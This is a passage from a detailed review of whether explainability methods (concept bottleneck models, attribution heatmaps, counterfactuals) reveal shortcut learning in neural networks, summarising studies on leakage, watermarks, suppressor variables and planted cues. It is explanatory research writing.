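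Their experiment with text is more convincing, because they knew which model had the shortcut. They trained one model to find answers in passages where the answer was always in the first sentence, and another on passages where it could be anywhere. The first sentence received about half of the attribution in many of the biased model's explanations, but only about 10% in most of the other model's. The procedure still assumes that the explanations are faithful, as Cinà and colleagues point out. It makes the expectation precise enough for a result to contradict it, but cannot show that the explanation depends on what the model relies on.

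### Reading steps, driving rules and marked regions

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) lists the steps a model should follow to answer questions about a passage. Suppose the passage dates one film to 2003 and another to 1932, and the question is which came out earlier. The model should recognise that the question compares dates, find the date of each film, and choose the film with the earlier date. If it does this, changing "earlier" to "later" in the question should change its answer.

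The researchers tested five language models of the BERT family, which are small by current standards. The best, RoBERTa-large, scored 99.4 out of 100 on a set of comparison questions and 98.9 after the change. Two other tests revealed weaknesses that the model's ordinary scores had not shown. Its score on comparison questions fell to 77.2 when they used opposites that had not appeared in the training questions. On questions that require working out whom a pronoun refers to, it scored 92.0 on the original passages and 70.7 on passages edited to have a different answer.

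Ray Choudhury and colleagues also checked how often attributions gave the expected words more weight than other words. On comparison questions, the rate under integrated gradients, an attribution method, was 34% for RoBERTa-large and 86% for BERT-small, the weakest model. Under occlusion, which masks each word in turn, the rates were 67% and 16%. The two methods ranked these two models in opposite orders, so writing down the expected steps was not enough to show which models followed them.

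In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) state what they expect of a model as semantic requirements, which are rules about how it should respond to what its inputs mean. One says that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, a driving network shall not accelerate. Writing this rule in terms of pixels would be impractical because lanes and vehicles vary so much in appearance. To test a requirement, the researchers fine-tune an image generator on training images that satisfy the "if" part, generate new ones, and check the network's output on each. They found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in the main study.

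These requirements concern only the output. A network that held back because it detected the other car's shadow would meet them as long as the shadow was there. To rule this out, the requirements would also have to specify what should cause the network to hold back.

When people expect a model to use a particular part of a picture, they can mark that part and measure how well the heatmap agrees. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan measure how much the highlighted and marked regions overlap, and how often the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the marked region. They added a shortcut to pictures of handwritten digits by putting a small square in the corner whose colour depended on the digit. A network trained on these pictures got 99.6% of similar test pictures right, and one trained on pictures with randomly coloured squares got 98.1%. The brightest point was on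 the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the network trained with the shortcut, and in 69.9% for the network trained with random colours.

The brightest point could reveal this shortcut because the colour was in the corner and not in the digit itself. The scores also depend heavily on the attribution method. In a survey of 195 image classifiers, the average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another, which was applicable to only 150 of them. A pass mark of 0.3 would have failed every model under the first method. Classifiers with higher agreement did not adapt better to a new set of pictures, so agreement is not enough to support the transfer premise.

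### Models that must pass through named concepts

Developers can also build the expected concepts into the model. The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the answer from those concepts. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for German traffic signs. The first part of this model gives a yes or no for each of 43 concepts, such as "triangular" or "red border", and the second part names the sign from these answers alone. The requirement to detect roadworks signs then becomes separate requirements to detect the white background, the red border, the triangle and the construction symbol.

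This made errors easier to trace. When the best of these models mistook a roadworks sign for a yield sign, its list of concepts showed that it had missed the symbol. On average, the bottleneck models were 97.3% accurate, compared with 99.1% for ordinary networks. In one test, the model got every concept right for 12,288 signs and named all of them correctly. It also correctly named 57 signs for which it got at least one concept wrong.

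However, a correct list of concepts does not show how the model produced it. Costa de Araujo and colleagues assigned concepts to each type of sign, so every roadworks sign has the same concepts. A network could recognise the whole sign first and then output the concepts assigned to that type.

A concept unit can also encode information beyond its concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts. They then reduced the bottleneck to one concept, so that the second part of the model received a single number for each X-ray. They also trained a predictor on the concept's true value. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. When they trained both parts of the bottleneck model together, the error was 0.44 to 0.50. If the number had encoded only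 the concept, the model should not have beaten a predictor given the concept's true value, so the number must have contained other information about the grade.

The first part of the model can pass extra information to the second because its concept scores are continuous. Suppose any score above 0.5 means "bone spur present". The first part could output 0.6 for a mild case and 0.9 for a severe one. Both scores would correctly indicate a bone spur, but the second part could also read the severity from them. This is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains it using information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Rewarding a unit for predicting its concept makes it sufficient but does not make it minimal.

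*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains the model after giving each training picture the concept labels of a different picture. The labels then contain no information about the picture, so a model that works only through them should do no better than guessing. In the paper's leakage tests, its own model showed no sign of leakage, but one that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly. A low leakage score can be misleading. One design in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored almost zero because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer directly from the picture.

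Developers can reduce leakage by training the second part on true concepts, so it never learns to use the decimals. In Margeloiu and colleagues' one-concept test, this brought the error to between 0.58 and 0.79, close to the error of the predictor given the true value. Rounding each concept to yes or no, as the traffic-sign model does, removes the decimals. But neither remedy controls which part of the picture a concept comes from. In bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and heatmaps for "leg colour" missed the leg, whether they trained the two parts together or separately. They add that the heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concepts.

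Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, change the input outside the region that shows a concept and measure whether the concept's score changes, instead of using heatmaps. A "red fruit" unit that responds to the fruit bowl would fail this test, as did many of the models they examined. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) suggests that the labels may be part of the cause. In the standard bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the relevant part is not visible. The paper argues for labelling each picture separately before concluding that such models cannot learn concepts from the right features.

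*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because people can rarely list every concept a task needs. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled units was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. The two recognised the concepts about equally well. The larger model's answers improved when someone corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five units it weighted most heavily for a species were also in the restricted model's top five.

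This is a good argument for using the larger model, but not for claiming that its predictions are based on the 22 concepts. The extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that nobody has named, which might be the shape of the beak or the branch the bird is sitting on. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but considers them a problem of neural networks in general.

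A unit that usually identifies wing patterns correctly is weak evidence that a model has learned the concept. The unit should also respond to changes in the wing and ignore changes elsewhere, and overriding the unit's value should change the model's answer appropriately. If the claim is that the model identifies species by wing pattern, the unit must not pass on other information about the species.

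### More than one correct method

Suppose a network must determine whether the sum of two whole numbers is even. It could add them and check the last digit, or it could check whether both are odd or both are even. Both methods give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so an inspector who expected addition and found no evidence of it would be wrong to report a shortcut.

Bang and colleagues found something similar when they trained three copies of a network to recognise smiles. All three were 92% to 93% accurate. The brightest point of the heatmap was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one copy and in 0.2% for another, where it was more often on the nose. For the third, it was on the mouth in 39% and on the nose in 30%. If the stated expectation had been that the network uses the mouth, the second copy would have failed. But people can also recognise a smile from the rest of the face,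 so that failure would not prove that the copy uses a shortcut.

Unlike another correct method, a shortcut gives wrong answers on some inputs to which the task applies. When an explanation describes an unexpected method, the inspector should therefore look for an input on which that method would fail. Which inputs count depends on how people will use the model. Bang and colleagues suggest that if people are likely to wear masks, developers may prefer a smile detector that does not need the mouth, even though the original expectation would favour one that relies on it.

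The more exactly someone states the expected method, the more of the other correct methods they exclude. The most exact statements are high-level causal models, which set out an algorithm as a diagram of named variables. This precision is useful for claiming that the network follows one particular algorithm, but unnecessary for only ruling out shortcuts.

### When the expectation is wrong

One of Mozumder and colleagues' requirements is that a driving network slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network very often failed to do so, but the researchers found that the red light in these cases was still too far away to require slowing down. The test therefore showed a fault in the requirement, which they suggest a developer might fix by adding "within 25 metres".

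The test can also be at fault. The researchers inspected 30 failures on a requirement about green lights and a clear road, and found a car close in front in every one because the image generator had not learned the distance properly. After they changed the generator's training pictures, only one test in 1,000 failed.

People may also be unaware of a valid cue. Ray Choudhury and colleagues say that if a model predicted patients' health from drug interactions that nobody yet knows about, experts would accept this as a discovery, but they would not accept predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films. The proposed standard is that competent people should find the cue relevant once they learn of it.

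This standard is reasonable, but it lets an inspector approve a cue after seeing it, and the inspector can usually think of a reason to do so. Stating the expectation in advance was meant to prevent this. A revised expectation, like the astronomers' revised assumption about Uranus, therefore needs its own test, here on patients who were not in the original data.

### Fixing the test before seeing the results

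Even a precise expectation offers little protection if the people who run the test can choose which explanations to show. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a woman whose loan application is rejected. The lender tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so by its own rule it should have shown her the explanation that changes only her sex. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's actual ranking rule.

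To see whether an auditor could detect selective reporting, they used a standard dataset of personal records and a program that searches for counterfactuals by making random changes. They varied the random seeds of the model and the search. For each choice of seeds, they ran the search once with every feature open to change and once with sensitive features excluded. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average to flip an answer, even though it had fewer features to choose from. The search stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so chance can affect the number of changes more than the restriction does. An auditor who looked only at the quality of the explanations therefore could not reliably tell selective reporting from ordinary variation.

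Access to the provider's code and seeds helps, but it is not always enough. In another example, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features while secretly avoiding sex, relationship and marital status. An audit of ten cases found nothing wrong, though an audit of 100 would have found eight in which an available explanation changed fewer features than the one given. A provider could also look at all the candidate explanations first and then announce a respectable rule that favours the one it likes.

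Honest researchers have similar freedom. In a test on artificial data, Cinà and colleagues found that the explanations were less consistent than they had expected. They then removed a feature unrelated to the hypothesis from their distance measure, and the median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09. The change was sensible and they reported it openly, but a researcher who makes such changes only after disappointing results will tend to end up with explanations that fit the hypothesis.

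Hinns and colleagues recommend constraining the explanation procedure beforehand, declaring the seeds and combining results over several of them. For a claim about intended structure, the plan should also specify the hypothesis, the attribution method, the inputs and the result that would count as failure. Publishing the code afterwards is not a substitute, because an auditor who exactly reproduces the reported run learns that the procedure can produce that explanation, but not how many other runs the provider threw away.

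## Whether input highlights depend on what a model learned

Fixing a test in advance stops people from picking a flattering explanation, but the explanation may still not depend on the model. Researchers have studied this dependence most closely for feature attribution, by proving theorems and by controlling what a network could learn.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It describes only the effect of tiny changes in that input. Suppose an output equals an input x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

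Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline b, often an all-black picture. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for input i between b and x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

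SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. With two inputs, the formula is

attribution of input 1 = ½·[v(1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

where v is the model's average output when only the listed inputs are known. The formula averages what input 1 adds on its own and what it adds once input 2 is known. But the average output depends on how the unknown inputs are filled in, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that this produces several different Shapley attributions for the same model.

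The choice matters for the one-line classifier, whose score is a·s + (1 − a)·h and whose training pictures always have matching shape s and hue h. For a picture with s = h = 1, if SHAP fills in the unknown input independently of the known one, shape gets a and hue gets 1 − a, as they should. If SHAP instead uses values that occur alongside the known input, knowing either input reveals the other, so v(shape), v(hue) and v(both) all equal 1 and each input gets ½ for any a. Hue would get half the credit even when a = 1 and the classifier ignores it.

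Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include SHAP's developers, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the application. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses a shortcut needs the version that is true to the model, because the other can fail the dependence premise completely.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. With weights w, the basic rule is

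relevance of input i = (wᵢxᵢ / sum of all wₖxₖ) × relevance of the neuron

and the method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. One variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Another, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately.

For a model that adds up weighted inputs, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LRP both give each input a score of wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value. SHAP's model-based version does too if the inputs average zero. The methods can disagree in a deep network, but they still tend to give low scores to inputs whose values are close to the baseline, which matters when the inputs are pixels.

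### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut by training networks on three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. The versions differed only in their watermarks. In one, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

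They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The scores below are AUCs, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 when the watermark was still associated with dogs and 0.79 when it no longer was, so they had learned to rely on it. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on every test, so they had not learned it as a shortcut.

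Next, Clark and colleagues made heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based form of SHAP, both variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older method that also sends signals back from the output to the pixels. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels were, on average, as important as those of the whole picture. The table shows their results for the watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs.

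| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The watermark scored highest for the networks that had never seen one in training and so could not have learned it as a shortcut. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, gave similar scores. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, and Integrated Gradients gave it about 22% of the total importance in the networks that relied on it and 20% in the networks trained with an uninformative watermark.

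Clark and colleagues also found that the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

The second range slightly understates the difference, because half of the pictures in the calculation had no watermark. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training explained roughly 9% to 19% of the variation. This is still too little to diagnose a network from one heatmap. Suppose a network has even odds of having learned the shortcut, and Integrated Gradients values follow a bell curve. A value above the midpoint between the two averages then raises the probability that the network learned the shortcut from 0.5 to only about 0.64.

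Averaging over hundreds of pictures removes much of the noise. But to interpret an average of 1.8, an inspector still needs to train a network without the shortcut and compare its score.

### The same picture in different numbers

A picture's brightness can be coded with 1 as the lightest value and 0 as the darkest, or the other way round. Clark and colleagues reversed the usual coding and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as they had before, including the drop from 0.92 to 0.78 when the informative watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

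The heatmaps changed a great deal. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

The formulas make this less surprising. A pale watermark has large pixel values under the usual coding, far from the baseline of zero, but values close to zero under the reversed coding, so the factor xᵢ − bᵢ shrinks. Integrated Gradients is then comparing the picture with a white one instead of a black one, which is a legitimate but different comparison. Someone who reads the heatmap as showing what the network relies on would have no reason to expect it to depend on this choice.

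Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second study with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In one version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 on pictures where brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, the importance given to lightness mostly depended on the test picture's brightness, regardless of how the network had been trained.

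They conclude that these heatmaps mainly show what stands out in an image. Clark et al. (2024) similarly found in an earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, that popular methods often did not do significantly better than random scores or edge detectors at picking out the informative parts of an image.

### How far the watermark study reaches

The results show that people cannot infer, as they commonly do, that a network learned a watermark as a shortcut because the watermark is bright in a heatmap. They are weaker evidence that the heatmaps were wrong about what influenced the network. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark was disrupting their answers, so a faithful heatmap might well highlight it.

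Clark and colleagues also discarded the direction of each contribution by taking absolute values, so a pixel that counted towards "dog" and one that counted equally against it got the same importance. A network that relies on the watermark might give the watermark's pixels mostly positive contributions to "dog", while one that only corrects for the watermark might give them mixed signs. Signed heatmaps could therefore separate the two networks better than these figures suggest.

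The researchers tested only small convolutional networks of one design and left the methods at their default settings. Tuning might help, but Clark and colleagues argue that it requires examples of what a heatmap should highlight, which people looking for an unknown shortcut do not have. The methods' developers do not appear to have published a response.

The study weakens one of the best-known successes of heatmaps, their highlighting of the copyright tag in the horse pictures. A heatmap might have highlighted a tag that stands out regardless of what the classifier had learned. But the tests that erased and pasted the tag still show that the classifier relied on it.

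### An irrelevant input that a correct rule needs

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can highlight something that has nothing to do with the answer, without the model having learned a shortcut. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show why with two inputs. Let the correct answer y be +1 or −1, and let n be random noise unrelated to y. The model receives

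x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n

so x₁ contains the answer mixed with noise, and x₂ contains only the noise. A model that sees x₂ alone can do no better than guess. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so subtracting x₂ gives the right answer every time. An input like x₂ is called a suppressor, because it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input.

If y = 1 and n = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The gradients are 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives 4 and −3, and x₂ appears almost as important as x₁. If n = −3, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the attributions are −2 and +3, so the useless input x₂ seems to support the right answer while the useful input x₁ seems to oppose it. LRP gives the same numbers, as does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. A counterfactual explanation also changes both inputs, because the point nearest to (4, 3) with a score of zero is (3.5, 3.5).

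Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input, as Wilming and colleagues show in a more general version of the example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on data built to contain suppressors and found that many performed poorly.

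Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to change with age, so a good model may use the patient's age to work out what blood pressure to expect. An attribution would then highlight age, and a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a sound model. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex on another input.

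A common way to check an attribution is to delete the inputs it ranks highly and see whether the model gets worse. A suppressor such as x₂ passes this check, because deleting it leaves the model with y + n and lowers its accuracy. The attribution to x₂ is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the model relies on x₂ to cancel the noise, but this does not show that x₂ is a shortcut.

Editing an input by hand can mislead for the same reason. Changing x₂ alone changes the score, but if the noise rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the score stays the same. A test for a shortcut should therefore change the cue as it would change in real data. For a translucent watermark, this means laying it over the animal again, so that it alters the pixels underneath as it did in training.

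### Use by the model and association with the answer

Some methods give suppressors no credit. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together across the data. The model x₁ − x₂ outputs y, so its output has zero covariance with x₂. Wilming and colleagues found that a few other methods that use the statistics of the training data also give x₂ a score of zero.

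The one-line classifier shows a drawback of this property. On the training data, its output and the hue both equal the shape, so Pattern gives hue full credit whatever the value of a. The table compares gradient and covariance when the two digits are equally common.

| Input | Change in score when only this input rises by 1 | Covariance with the score |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ in the rule x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 0 |
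| Hue, when a = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hue, when a = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Shape, when a = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A cue is a shortcut only if the model uses it and it is associated with the answer. The gradient alone would wrongly flag x₂, and covariance alone would wrongly flag hue in a classifier that ignores it. Requiring both rules out these two cases and still flags hue at a = 0.2. Clark and colleagues likewise recommend combining a trained model with a separate test of each input against the answer.

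Shape also has two non-zero entries, and a reader can't tell from the numbers that it is the intended cue. Someone has to have specified that beforehand. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that people cannot reliably use attributions to diagnose models without knowing how the data arose. This seems too strong for cases like the digits, where people already know what the inputs mean and have decided which should count. It is fairer for medical records, where it may be unclear whether an unexpected input is a shortcut, a suppressor or a real sign of disease.

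### What an attribution alone cannot determine

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what an attribution reveals about how a model responds to a small change in one input. An inspector might want to know whether a pixel in a watermark affects the output, or whether a higher income would make a loan more likely. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for some widely used methods, the attribution can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

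The theorem covers methods that are complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline has some weight on values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
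- The set of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood, joined to straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Now take any two behaviours that someone wants to tell apart, such as "the pixel has no effect" and "the pixel has an effect". Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the former, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the latter, each for the model on which the test does worst. For any test that sees only the attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

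specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss has 0.5 of each and so does as well as any such test.

An example with one input shows why. Let x = 1 and the baseline be 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). The first model is f(x) = x − 1, which rises everywhere. The second is f(x) = 1 − x between 0.9 and 1.1, so it falls there, but below 0.9 it follows a straight line down to −1 at x = 0. Both have f(1) = 0 and f(0) = −1, so both get an attribution of +1. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The attribution depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, and a flexible model can behave differently there than it does near x.

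This worst-case result shows that a network could represent such models, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

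The image experiments tested individual pixels, each changed by at most 10% of its range. People usually read a heatmap by region, and a shortcut such as a watermark covers many pixels and can disappear completely. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs, but these experiments provide little evidence about how well a heatmap locates a large cue.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every way of inspecting a model. For linear models, attributions do show how the output responds to changes in the input. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Knowledge of how training works might rule out the models that cause the problem. An inspector can also skip attribution and query the model directly, changing the input many times and observing the output. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate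 that about 20,000 queries would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Planted words and planted coughs

Some experiments have had more success, especially when the shortcut is a few words or a short stretch of sound. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one word determined the label. In the others, a word determined the label only if another word was present, or the label depended on the order of two words.

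The researchers first confirmed that the models relied on these words. Models trained with the shortcut labeled at least 99.7% of texts correctly when the labels followed the planted words, while models trained on the original texts got 50%. The researchers then measured what share of the top-ranked words were planted, counting only the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the range across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut for two older types of language model, BERT and the LSTM.

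| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by its length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, masked-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. A word's gradient has one component for each number in the model's representation of the word. The top row measures the gradient's overall length, which worked very well for BERT. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components instead, which let positive and negative ones cancel, the share for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46.

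Heatmaps can therefore find a shortcut, but a method that works on one model may not work on another. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every shortcut that consisted of one word, but only 35% of the planted words in long film reviews where the shortcut needed a second word. An inspector who does not know the shortcut's form cannot tell which row of the table applies.

These scores also measure only how often a method finds the planted words in models that had learned the shortcut, not how often it would highlight the same odd words in a model that had never learned to use them. The watermark study suggests that comparing the two kinds of model matters.

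Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, made such a comparison, at least for an example recording. They added a cough to every "happy" recording in a set of emotional speech. A model trained on the altered recordings scored an AUC of 0.943 at recognising happiness, up from 0.761 with the originals, so the coughs were a strong shortcut.

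The researchers divided each recording into pieces a tenth of a second long and silenced different sets of them, making about 3,000 altered versions, to find out what the model relied on. They ran the model on each version and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the model's output from which pieces were missing. They scored each piece's importance by how much it mattered to the forest's predictions. The method located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a piece with the cough scored higher than a piece without it about 92% of the time.

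This method queries the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, and needs no gradients. Its explanation also changed with what the model had learned. In a happy recording with an added cough, the most important piece for a model trained without coughs was the word "great", with smaller peaks at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful".

But the method also gave the cough some importance in the model trained without coughs. Bolaños and colleagues think this reasonable, since that model's training data probably contained few coughs and the sound may have affected its output. They do not report how well the method located coughs in that model across all the recordings. If the AUC there were 0.6, the 0.92 would be strong evidence that the highlights show what a model has learned to rely on. If it were 0.85, much of the apparent success would come from the cough being an unusual sound.

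## Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

The researchers who planted words and coughs knew where to look, but an inspector who suspects nothing has to come across an input that contains the cue and then notice it. The copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so ten random heatmaps had an 89% chance of including at least one picture with the tag. If a cue appears in 1% of the pictures, that chance is about 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 heatmaps. Delzer and Bender point out that heatmaps of pictures without the cue may look valid even when the model uses a shortcut.

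### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it. They trained networks to judge a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. In each task, they planted a cue in one class of images: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

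To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had put in other classes. They called the network a shortcut model if it then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the cue's class. They called it clean if it moved fewer than 10% for each of the three cues.

They tried three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, TCAV and influence functions. In TCAV, the inspector supplies example pictures of a concept and measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that concept. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's error on a given test picture.

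For the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used a score of visual similarity. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the shortcut model's heatmap for a picture with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high score means that the method finds a cue the inspector already suspects.
- **Cause for concern:** the shortcut model's heatmap against the clean model's, for a picture without the cue. A high score means that the inspector has little to notice.
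- **False alarm:** the same two models' heatmaps for a picture with the cue. A high score means that the clean model also seems to use the cue.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.

| Comparison | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
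|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

All four methods picked out the tag but not the blur. The blur result is slightly uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

The methods also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's heatmaps matched the ideal shortcut heatmap slightly better in the clean models (0.76) than in the shortcut models (0.71). This agrees with the watermark study, in which heatmaps mostly followed what stood out in the picture.

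The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The two models' heatmaps did differ on pictures without the tag, since scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. They nevertheless conclude that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to an unknown cue. The difference could come from the shortcut or from ordinary variation between two separately trained networks. Comparing pairs of clean models would have shown how much variation to expect.

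### Why the blur went unnoticed

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For a tag, the location is nearly enough to identify the evidence. If the heatmap highlights the background, the network could be using an object there, the colour or the sharpness. Blur is a lack of detail, so there may be no edge or patch for the method to mark. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that attribution methods cannot highlight the absence of a feature and can miss a model's sensitivity to size or colour.

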